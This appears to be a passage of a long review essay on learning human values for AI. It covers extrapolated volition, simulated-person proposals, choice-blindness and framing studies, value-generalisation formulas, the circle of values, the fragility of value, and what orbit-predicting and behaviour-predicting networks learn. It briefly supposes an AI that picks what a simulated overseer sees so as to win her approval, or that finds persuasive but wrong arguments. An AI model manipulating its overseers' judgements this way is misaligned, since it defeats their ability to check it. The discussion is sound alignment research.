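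When he combines volitions, he gives more weight to strong and settled wishes, so a clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 per cent. Later in the same essay he is less sure that these rules belong in the starting procedure, because they might make it too hard to change. He sees the procedure's main job as finding out what procedure people would prefer and then replacing itself with that one. If people turn out not to want their extrapolated volitions carried out, it should shut down.

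Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restated the idea. In this version, the AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. This applies wherever most of them would predictably want the same thing. The article presents this as a goal only for people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI with complicated targets.

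### Trusting one person's judgement

Simulated Maria's answers are a proxy for her values, just as the raters' labels were. Maxwell and Wentworth argued about how much this matters in their 2020 exchange. Maxwell had suggested aiming an AI at what a committee of famous moral philosophers would endorse, and Wentworth objected that this was only a proxy. Maxwell pointed out that the moral judgements of an upload (a running copy of someone's brain) are also a proxy, no matter how faithful the copy or how kind the person. He thought Wentworth was rejecting a good option because it wasn't perfect.

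Wentworth replied that he wouldn't let any upload launch nuclear weapons without at least a second key and many other safeguards, and he expected powerful AI to be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also thought that even well-meaning people can't think through enough consequences to handle that much power, and that sooner or later they would do terrible harm by accident.

Maxwell answered that a few people already have the power to start a nuclear war. He warned that if cautious people wait for a perfect plan, incautious people may build the first powerful AI. He added that someone whose AI does what she wants could tell it to stop her from making disastrous mistakes. Wentworth doubted that an imperfect plan would help much. He thought that either people find the right method and the risk nearly disappears, or they are gambling and can't do much to improve the odds.

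They were partly answering different questions. Maria's judgement may be an excellent guide to her own life even if she shouldn't be trusted to run the world. An assistant that only decides how to handle her letters doesn't need the safeguards that Wentworth wanted for nuclear weapons. Maxwell's last suggestion is sensible for mistakes that nearly everyone would recognise, such as starting a war. It helps less with choices like reading the diary to find out why her sister is unhappy, because the AI would already have to know whether Maria would consider that a mistake. Each decision could require approval from a second copy of Maria, but all the copies would have the same blind spots.

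### What Maria can see

If simulated Maria saw only the calm breakfast, she would misjudge the night her sister read the diary, just as the raters did. The owner could show her the whole night, but he would have to know that it mattered. In another case the important event might be a phone call in a different city.

Christiano avoids this by letting the simulated person investigate for herself. With an unlimited computer, she can search a simulated world for as long as she likes and create helpers to search with her. She still faces the pointers problem, since nothing in a molecular model marks which molecules make up a diary. But she knows what she is looking for, while the owner may not.

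If the AI decided what the simulated person saw, it could pick whatever made her approve. One participant in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* therefore wanted her to take no input from the AI at first. She could examine it later, once she had worked out how to do so safely.

### What Maria knows about herself

Maria could have a full view of the world and still be wrong about why she acts as she does. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Participants then looked at the chosen photograph again and explained their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of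 these swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions, which may matter more to people than faces do, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve statements, some about current issues such as whether governments should monitor email. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. When the experimenter asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

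Researchers outside the Swedish group that discovered the effect have found it too. Andrés Rieznik and colleagues reported it for political opinions in Argentina, in *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions* (2017). How often people notice the change varies a good deal with the task.

These experiments are a reason not to take Maria's explanations at face value. They are a weaker objection to the whole procedure, because the owner can compare what she says with what she does and show her the comparison. Maria may deny that she looks through her partner's phone because she feels insecure. If she sees that she did it on 28 of her 30 worst days and almost never on other days, she may change her mind. But the experiments also raise the possibility that she had no settled opinion before she was asked.

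### When the questions change the answer

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. They varied the order in which participants judged familiar moral cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone either diverts it towards one person or pushes a man into its path. Philosophers were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they considered the push first. The order affected them about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, although people might hope to get such principles from careful reflection.

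Schwitzgebel and Cushman found such effects again in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions and descriptions of the case. The delay didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion.

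The second study also used a well-known problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. In their 1981 experiment, 72 per cent chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same average result. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 2014 and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

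Later work is slightly more favorable to experts. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists for five biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). Some of the biases affected the ethicists, but in some cases slightly less than they affected laypeople. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that most moral judgements in framing experiments would have been the same under either wording. So if Maria gave an interviewer a clear answer, she would often give the same answer if he worded the question differently, but he couldn't assume she would.

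Questions can also create a preference where there was little or none. The social security experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite is from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They asked 55 business students to turn the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, say whether they would pay it for each of several products, and then state the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Replications have had mixed results. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, but a 2021 meta-analysis found a moderate effect on average.

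There is better evidence that making a choice can change what people prefer. Early experiments asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen item's rating usually rose. But M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed, because the choice may reveal a small difference that the first rating missed. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Maya Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 studies that ruled out this explanation and still found an effect.

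Explaining an opinion can have a similar effect. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions, and the participants' opinions shifted toward the false answers. The shift was still present a week later and was much larger among those who had given arguments for the false answers. They found the same in a second, larger experiment. Asking simulated Maria to justify her answers might therefore entrench whatever she happened to say first, even though it seems like a good way to help her reflect.

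A simulation has a clear advantage over these experiments, because the owner can return Maria to the same starting state and ask her in both orders, whereas a philosopher can meet the trolley cases for the first time only once. With ten questions, he could try a large sample of the 3,628,800 possible orders. Order isn't a problem if her answer is always the same, but if it varies, he still has to decide which answer to use, even though he has measured the variation precisely.

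### A hundred years of thinking

Christiano's proposal may involve reflection that lasts for centuries, and the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* describes several ways this could go wrong. Someone trapped in a box to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and give a wrong answer out of spite. If ending the simulation depends on finishing the task, she might think mainly about her approaching death. With an unlimited computer, she could give herself endless pleasure and never work on the question. She would also soon realise she is in a hypothetical situation, which might change how much she thinks hypothetical people matter.

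Christiano replied that the person could start by making herself a very pleasant place to live and creating a community to work with. He accepted that her values might change in other ways, for example because she discovers that she is hypothetical. A commenter pointed out that her first decisions about the environment would influence all her later ones. Another thought it was far too hard for one person to organise a productive society of simulated people and keep everyone's values from drifting.

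The simulated Maria might also look after herself. If Maria's values are partly selfish, the simulated Maria could use her influence over the AI to benefit simulated people, and the original Maria would get nothing. Telling the simulated Maria whom to help would fix this only if she still cared about the instruction.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more general worry about long reflection in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). He suggested that people's values may work well enough in familiar circumstances but badly in very unfamiliar ones, as machine learning systems do. An AI sincerely trying to help someone work out what she wants might find arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. So a century of expert argument could take Maria further from what she cares about, even if she is delighted with the result.

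The owner could let the original Maria review the conclusions. Yudkowsky's notion of distance supports something like this, since he trusts an outcome less if the person's present self couldn't understand it. Between ordinary people he is stricter, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. But a rule that strict would also block real progress. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to go far enough to discover that something we now think harmless is as bad as slavery, and we may reject that conclusion at first.

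Wei Dai also suspects that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on what earns them status. Some of these influences make people want to protect their views from further reflection. A procedure that lets people reflect only as they wish would leave those views unexamined, while one that makes them reflect anyway would override their current wish to protect them.

### Different roads, different endings

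If every reasonable way of reflecting led Maria to the same conclusions, the owner's choices wouldn't matter much. Yudkowsky thought this might happen, but he also thought different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones. He suggested that the procedure could survey the possible definitions and see whether one stood out. But he admitted that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers have to supply the first definition.

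*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* predicts that the endings will differ. It argues that Christiano's plan hides choices about values inside technical ones, such as what to leave out of the brain model and how long to run it. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has good intuitions about how many centuries a simulated person should spend on the subject. The essay also considers the hopeful possibility that the best answer is clear enough that anyone who thinks for long enough will move towards it, but argues that this is too uncertain to rely on when the future is at stake.

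The experiments in this area last minutes or, at most, weeks, so they can't show whether centuries of reflection would erase the effects of an early question or strengthen them. By the end, Maria might have forgotten which case she considered first, or she might have based a whole philosophy on it.

### What brute force achieves here

Questioning a simulation deals well with the objection that no record covers new cases, because the owner can describe a device that nobody has built and hear what Maria thinks of it. It also helps with the objection that the pattern appears in none of the runs, because Maria can answer in the terms in which she values things, such as "I'd never read that, it's private." The owner still has to connect the simulation to a keyboard or a voice, but he doesn't have to work out from the simulated molecules that she respects privacy.

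The amount of computation required remains a practical problem. Christiano's AI needs only reasonable beliefs about what the reflection would conclude, and forming them could take much less computation than running the reflection. But one commenter feared that if reasoning turned out not to be enough, the AI might use up the universe's resources on the calculation.

Asking a simulated person what she values still leaves her values underdetermined, though in a different way. Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly anti-rational Maria would tell the interviewer the opposite of what she wants, and the simulated person's answers alone can't rule out that she is like Maria. The owner can decide to treat her considered answers as her values, and for many purposes that is sensible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be derived from observation.

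If "values" means what Maria would endorse on reflection, asking the simulated Maria is the only method so far that tries to produce the answer directly. The designer then has to choose which version of her to start with, what she can learn, who talks to her, when she stops, and what to do if two versions disagree. He can leave many of these choices to Maria, but he still has to decide which version to ask and in what circumstances.

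## Values in cases that have no precedent

Simulated Maria can give her view of any device the owner describes, but he has to ask about each one separately. If her values followed a short pattern, he could find it once and use it to work out her view of new devices. The comparison between Maria's friend and the model's owner has so far assumed that such a pattern exists and that the friend can know it. People who study values disagree about whether it exists.

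### Running out of precedents

People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show an attitude towards. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, for instance, but he has never had to run away from one. Similarly, no record of behaviour shows how anyone feels about a headband that records dreams, because nobody has ever bought one or complained about one.

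A person's values can be represented as a function V that gives each outcome a number for how she would judge it if she encountered it. Her behaviour can reveal V for only some outcomes, so someone who inferred values from behaviour perfectly could still be wrong about the rest.

Data about other people can fill part of the gap. Spotify, for example, uses many other people's listening habits to predict whether you will like a band you have never heard. But de Font-Reaulx points out that many situations are too personal for other people's records to help much, and that some outcomes have no precedent at all. The gap also matters more as a system becomes more powerful. Unlike a program that only picks songs, a system that could cause a new kind of catastrophe has to be right about how people would value that outcome.

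People make such predictions all the time, though. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. A scorpion could hurt him, and he presumably cares about his health.

### Values that come from other values

The scorpion is bad because of what it might cause. De Font-Reaulx thinks that many of our values derive from others in this way, through our beliefs about causes. He writes the value of an outcome o as

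V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value that o has in itself, and the sum covers the outcomes x that o makes more or less likely. The impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value from x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)].

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination cuts her chance of flu from 0.20 to 0.05. Then

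Impact = (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = −5 + 20 = 15.

If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, vaccination is worth +15 to her. If a sore arm is worth −2 to her, vaccination is worth +13. If she is already immune, vaccination doesn't change her chance of flu, so it is worth nothing.

The inference also works in reverse. Someone who sees Miriam at the clinic can infer that she wants to be vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. They can then predict that she would welcome a flu nasal spray that nobody has invented yet. Someone who inferred only that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding couldn't predict this, and might keep offering her injections after flu had died out.

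The formula also applies to the dream recorder. Suppose Maria values her sister's secrets getting out at −50, and thinks a recorder in the house would raise the chance of that from 2 to 42 per cent. That contributes −20 to the recorder's value. Suppose also that her sister has nightmares, that Maria values their continuing at −40, and that a doctor could use the recordings to cut the chance that they continue from 50 to 20 per cent. That contributes +12. If nothing else matters, the recorder is worth −8 to Maria, so she would rather not have one.

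The probabilities must describe what would happen if someone brought o about, not what o is evidence of. If most vaccinated people were nurses who met flu patients every day, they might catch flu as often as everyone else even though the vaccine works. The sum must also count each consequence only once. The −100 for flu may already include the chance of missing a week's work, so adding a separate term for missed work would make vaccination look more valuable to Miriam than it is.

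De Font-Reaulx thinks neuroscience strongly supports this picture, because many studies find that the brain calculates expected values on a common scale. Much of that research uses simple choices, such as between snacks, so it is good evidence that people sometimes calculate this way but weaker evidence that most of their values are linked like this.

He leaves open what to do about false beliefs. Suppose smoking is worth 5 in itself to someone who believes it won't affect his health. Using his beliefs, the formula gives +5. If smoking raises his chance of an illness worth −1,000 by 20 percentage points, the formula with accurate probabilities gives 5 − 200 = −195. Both calculations are correct, and an assistant still needs to know which one to act on.

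### Where the chain ends

The formula passes value from one outcome to another, so some outcomes must already have value. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who says that a man may exercise to stay healthy and want to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. In the formula, pain has a negative r(o) with no further explanation.

The formula saves much work only if Maria has few basic values. If she had ten, anyone who knew them and her beliefs about causes could work out how she values a million other outcomes. De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex, and he is probably right about how people value vaccines and scorpions. But he doesn't list the basic values, and the things he says people care about include free speech, the survival of tigers and Liverpool scoring, which many fans want for its own sake.

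Basic values have to generalise too. Suppose Maria minds snooping in itself, even when it can't hurt anyone. Someone offers to show her the recorded dreams of a stranger who has died and left no family. Watching them would have no consequences she cares about, so her view depends on whether it counts as snooping. She can't work that out from her beliefs about causes. The formula extends values only along chains of cause and effect, so it can't extend a basic value to a new kind of thing.

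### Ten values in a circle

Psychologists have looked for structure among fairly basic values by surveying many people. In 1992 Shalom Schwartz proposed ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people one knows), tradition, conformity and security. He arranged them around a circle in roughly that order, with tradition and conformity sharing a slice and security next to power. Neighbouring values serve similar aims and opposite values conflict, so someone who cares a great deal about power should tend to care less about universalism.

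Researchers measure these values with two main questionnaires. In the older one, people rate items that each name a value. In the newer one, they read descriptions of imaginary people and compare themselves with each. Ten values make 45 pairs, and researchers calculate the correlation for each. If the values form a circle, the correlations should be highest between neighbours and lowest between opposites.

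Much of the early evidence that values form a circle came from multidimensional scaling, which places highly correlated values close together on a map. The maps from 40 countries looked circular, but researchers judged this largely by eye, and the method is biased towards producing circles.

Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, used a stricter test. They gathered 318 sets of correlations from 65 countries, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them into eight groups with similar patterns. Then they measured how well a circle fitted each group:

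| Main source of the samples | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German-speaking and Nordic countries, European Social Survey | 86,337 | Good fit |
| Latin European and Latin American students | 18,615 | Good fit |
| Latin European and English-speaking countries | 17,077 | Good fit |
| Nordic students | 11,152 | Order nearly right, but the software couldn't measure the fit |
| Europe, outside the European Social Survey | 19,399 | Order nearly right, but poor statistical fit |
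| English-speaking and Latin American countries, often with the older questionnaire | 4,743 | Good statistical fit, but all ten values bunched on one side |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 74,136 | Clear failure |
| Many regions | 20,220 | Clear failure |

The three groups with a good fit contain about half the people, and the two where the fit clearly fails contain more than a third. In both of those two groups, the values form two blocks, one including stimulation and power and the other including tradition and benevolence. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that people in these populations may divide values into modern and traditional ones. Region alone doesn't explain the failures, since Eastern European samples also appear in a group where the order is nearly right. Where all ten values bunch together, the likely cause is that some people rate everything highly.

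So human values do seem to have some structure, but the evidence for one circle that holds everywhere is much weaker.

### Patterns across people and within one person

All these correlations compare different people. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practised more, but a typist makes more mistakes when she types faster than usual. A pattern in a population can therefore be absent or reversed in each of its members. People who value tradition may also tend to value security because some families teach both, but Maria's regard for one may still have nothing to do with her regard for the other.

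Borg, Hertel and Hermann, in *Age and Personal Values*, therefore used two representative surveys to look for the circle of values within individuals as well as across them. They largely confirmed it at all ages. Older people were closer to values such as tradition and benevolence and further from stimulation and power, but the order of the values around the circle stayed much the same.

If the circle holds within one person and Maria rates benevolence highest, her ratings should fall gradually on both sides of it and be lowest opposite it on the circle. Two numbers giving her position on the map could then roughly replace her ten ratings. But the ratings are very general, and knowing that Maria puts benevolence first doesn't tell us whether she would watch a dead man's dreams. A survey taken only once also can't show what would happen to her other values if one changed.

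### The bottleneck argument

An online essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, gives an evolutionary reason to expect values to have few basic dimensions. It proposes that evolution routed motivation through a small number of narrow channels in the brain, so that a small genetic change could adjust behaviour locally. The essay leaves open which channels these are. If there are few channels, learning a person's values requires estimating only a few weights.

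To calculate the saving, the essay uses a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning from demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. A learner can then do nearly as well as the demonstrator after

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

demonstrations. Here ε is the shortfall the learner can accept, δ is the chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor, which determines how far ahead rewards matter. With the essay's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

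| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that learning complex values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations and so would be hopeless. But Abbeel and Ng's result gives a number that is always enough, and a learner might manage with far fewer. With ten features instead of a thousand, the learner needs a little under 200 times fewer demonstrations. However, the result takes the features as given, and anyone who had the right ten would already have solved much of the problem of pointing to values. The essay's author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

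The essay also proposes a test in which researchers ask people to choose between two options that bear on their values, then measure how well N answers predict further answers. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions should improve quickly until N reaches about 150, and slowly after that. To learn about Maria, the researchers would need to take all the answers from her, since answers pooled from many people would partly reflect how those people differ from one another. They would also need to include unfamiliar cases, because ten dimensions might predict her answers about diaries and phones very well but fail to predict her answers about dream recorders.

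One commenter objected to treating a small number of dimensions as a short description. A single direction inside a neural network may indicate how good something is, but a single direction may also indicate how much something resembles an elephant, and you couldn't explain elephants to an alien with one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the network already contains so much information about elephants.

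Another objection was that simple innate rewards don't imply simple values. A chess player may care only about whether she wins, loses or draws, but what she learns to value in a position depends on thousands of games. Similarly, Maria could have learned complicated values from a complicated life even if her innate drives were simple. The commenter thought human values are neither particularly simple nor so large that they fill the brain.

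### Many accidental values

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are numerous and accidental. In 2007 he borrowed the word "godshatter" from a Vernor Vinge novel to describe them. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but they couldn't have worked out which actions would do that. Instead, they inherited many separate desires, such as those for sweet food, sex, friends and play. We still have these desires when they don't help us reproduce, which is why people use contraception.

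Evolved tastes are a problem for anyone who hopes to derive most values from a few. Sweet food once mattered because it helped people survive, but people like sweetness for its own sake. Evolutionary history links the taste to survival, but a person need not know about that link. De Font-Reaulx's formula uses only the person's own beliefs, so it would have to treat sweetness as a basic value.

Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* states that what we would really want from the future has high algorithmic complexity, meaning that even the shortest program specifying it is long. This general claim is known as the complexity of value. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm defend a similar conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, using thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroeconomics.

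The complexity of human values has a limit because, as Arbital notes, all of it must in some sense be inside human brains. Byrnes has suggested that specifying the innate part alone would take thousands of lines of code. That is far more than ten numbers but shorter than many ordinary programs.

Yudkowsky also argues that value is fragile: leaving out one part of what we value can ruin the whole outcome. In his best-known example, a powerful agent with all our values except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

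How much it matters to leave out one of a person's values depends on how the values combine. Suppose a planner divides 100 units of effort among ten things Maria values. If each thing contributes the square root of the effort it gets and the contributions are added, an equal division scores 31.6. A planner that leaves out one of the ten and divides the effort equally among the rest scores 30, so Maria loses only about 5 per cent. If the contributions are multiplied instead, the second planner scores zero, because the omitted thing gets no effort and contributes nothing. The boredom example is persuasive because variety seems to multiply the value of other things, but it doesn't show that every human value works that way.

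The researcher Katja Grace has questioned whether value is fragile by comparing it to faces. A face also has many features, and a picture of one without a nose would look terrible, but image generators learn to produce faces with noses. A common reply is that producing a typical face is much easier than scoring every possible picture accurately enough that a real face scores highest. A search for the highest score will find any mistake in the scoring. So fragility is a bigger worry for a system that looks for the best possible future than for one that stays close to futures people already recognise as good.

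### Values learned from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks values come mainly from culture. He suggests that people learn concepts such as "fair" and "private" partly by predicting the language around them, and then come to associate good or bad feelings with those concepts through approval, punishment and more basic rewards. When hunger and danger aren't pressing, people often use these concepts to decide what they *should* do, and act on that. Millidge calls his account highly speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

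If Millidge is right, values spread to new cases by association. A good or bad feeling about one thing extends to whatever a person's mind places close to it, even if the two have no logical connection. He thinks this is how political opinions on unrelated subjects come to go together, and how propaganda works. Maria may feel more protective of a dream recorder's contents if she first hears it described as "a diary that writes itself" than if she first hears it described as a sleep monitor.

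There is a testable difference between this and de Font-Reaulx's account. On his formula, if Miriam has no basic feelings about vaccination, its value to her changes only when her beliefs about its effects change or when she comes to value those effects differently. On Millidge's account, its value could fall just because people she dislikes keep praising vaccines. De Font-Reaulx could include her new reluctance in r(o), but if r(o) has to include every such association, the formula explains much less. Each account is probably true of some values.

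Millidge doesn't think there is a coherent moral system to discover, but he thinks values are highly compressible. He compares them to a language, which people can learn from examples although no grammar captures every idiosyncrasy. The comparison gives some reason to hope that machines can learn values from text, but less reason to hope that someone could learn them from a molecular model of Maria alone, since they would have to find in her brain what she absorbed from a whole culture.

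### Cases that present values don't settle

All these accounts could be right about Maria's values and still leave some future cases undecided. Shah raised this kind of doubt in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, which is about learning human values well enough for a very powerful AI to pursue them in any circumstances.

Someone could simulate Maria in the year 2150 to find out what she would want there, but the simulation would need to include a history of how she got there, and different histories might give her different values. Shah suggested treating everything up to now as part of the person and adding invented memories after that. But he thought that if different experiences would make her a different person with different values, there was good reason to give up on finding her one true utility function. De Font-Reaulx defines value as how someone would judge an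 outcome if she encountered it, but even that judgment depends on how she comes to encounter it.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that even in more ordinary choices, two options can be "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose Maria can't choose between nursing and law. If the two careers were equal for her, an extra £100 a year for nurses would settle the matter, but it doesn't. A function such as V can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If Chang is right, even perfect knowledge of Maria's values wouldn't show that one career is better for her, though it's also possible that one is better and she doesn't know which.

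Many unprecedented cases have clear answers. Maria would oppose a new plague because it would kill people, and predicting this doesn't require simulating her. The answer is doubtful when her basic values conflict in a new way, or when a concept such as privacy has never been applied to anything similar.

The United States faced something like this in 1860, when the Constitution did not say explicitly whether a state could leave the Union. President James Buchanan concluded that leaving was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, agreed that it was illegal but concluded that he had to prevent it. Both men had the same text, and a more exact copy of it wouldn't have settled the question.

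Maria's view of the dream recorder may be equally unsettled. If so, her answer could depend on whether the simulation's owner calls the recorder a diary or a sleep monitor.

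## What models trained to predict people have learned

No existing model predicts everything Maria does, so researchers can't check whether such a model represents her respect for privacy. But they have trained networks to predict the motion of planets, the behavior of participants in psychology experiments and people's answers to surveys, and have tested what else those networks learned. The planets are the easiest case to judge because physicists already know the law that a network might have learned.

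### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had worked out that they travel in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's theory.

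A network trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the planets determine what happens next. A network that organised its knowledge around these quantities should quickly learn anything that depends on them in a simple way. Vafa and colleagues therefore made 100 small sets of orbits, each labelled using a different simple function of these quantities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set and had it label new orbits. The copies often gave similar labels to orbits in very different states, and often failed to do so when the states were very similar.

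The network did no better at predicting gravitational force. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that copied the force from the given points with the most similar true states did well, so those points contained enough information to predict the others. They then trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used software to search for a formula that described its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), that doesn't include distance.

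One could object that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could predict orbits well without representing mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by labelling two points in every test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. But the objection matters for people, because if Maria has a wish that never affects what she does, a network can learn to predict her just as well without representing the wish.

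Vafa and colleagues found something similar in experiments with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predicted legal moves. When they trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. A network could likewise represent a respectful Maria and a timid one the same way if both would do the same thing next.

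Someone could run this kind of test on a network that predicts Maria. They would label a few scenes with how much she would mind what happens in them, train the network on those labels, and see whether it extended them from diaries to phone data and medical records. A failure would show that the network doesn't naturally generalise in this way, but it could still contain the information. The test also needs a theory to compare the network with, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has an account of Maria's values that is agreed on the way Newton's law is in physics.

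### Why the network preferred ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Before training, the network had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, and training only partly corrected this. The best simple readout from the network's representation of the bins captured 86 per cent of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network couldn't calculate a force that depends on it.

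Liu and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary coordinates and varied how many positions each network could see. They checked how well they could read two things from its internal activity, the gravitational force and the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | Variation in force they could read | Variation in ellipse shape they could read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
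| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are enough to work out a planet's location and velocity, which are needed to apply Newton's law. With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse, which is Kepler's description of an orbit, and continue the curve. Training for accuracy favoured Kepler's description because the networks with longer memories predicted more accurately. Noise in any one position has less effect on an ellipse fitted through many.

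This complicates Wentworth's expectation that more resources will push predictors towards lower-level models, since in this small example a longer memory made the network more likely to represent the whole orbit. It also suggests that Vafa and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply to every predictive network, because small changes in design were enough to produce one that represented force. Liu and colleagues could detect this only because they knew what to look for. They speculate that such a network would handle unfamiliar situations better.

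### Centaur

Centaur is a network trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta that already contained a great deal of knowledge about people. For training data, they compiled Psych-101, a text version of 160 experiments with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They then added new parameters to Llama, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, and trained only those. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of the words that recorded people's choices.

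They trained on 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest. They also tried experiments that weren't in the training data. One kept a familiar task but replaced its story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task that had two, and a third used logic problems, which they had deliberately left out of training. The table converts their scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to what people actually did:

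| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | None available |

Musslick (2025) points out that a model can predict a person's next choice from her previous ones and still behave implausibly when it has to produce a whole series by itself. Binz and colleagues had checked for this in three experiments by feeding Centaur's own choices back to it. In one, it scored an average of 54.1 points and people scored 52.8. Centaur also reproduced some of the variety among people. Some simulated participants planned ahead, others repeated whatever had just been rewarded, and others mixed the two.

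Centaur is good evidence that one network can predict many kinds of behaviour, but it captures little about any particular person. Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues say it neglects individual differences such as age and personality. Centaur could infer from Maria's earlier choices in an experiment that she likes to try new options, but those choices would be unlikely to reveal how she treats a diary.

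### Where Centaur's accuracy comes from

People often repeat their last choice, or switch from it, in regular ways. Xie and Zhu reanalysed Centaur in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* and found that much of its advantage over the specialised models comes from these patterns. Centaur beat those models even when the researchers removed the task from its input, but did worse than them on some tasks when the researchers removed the history of choices.

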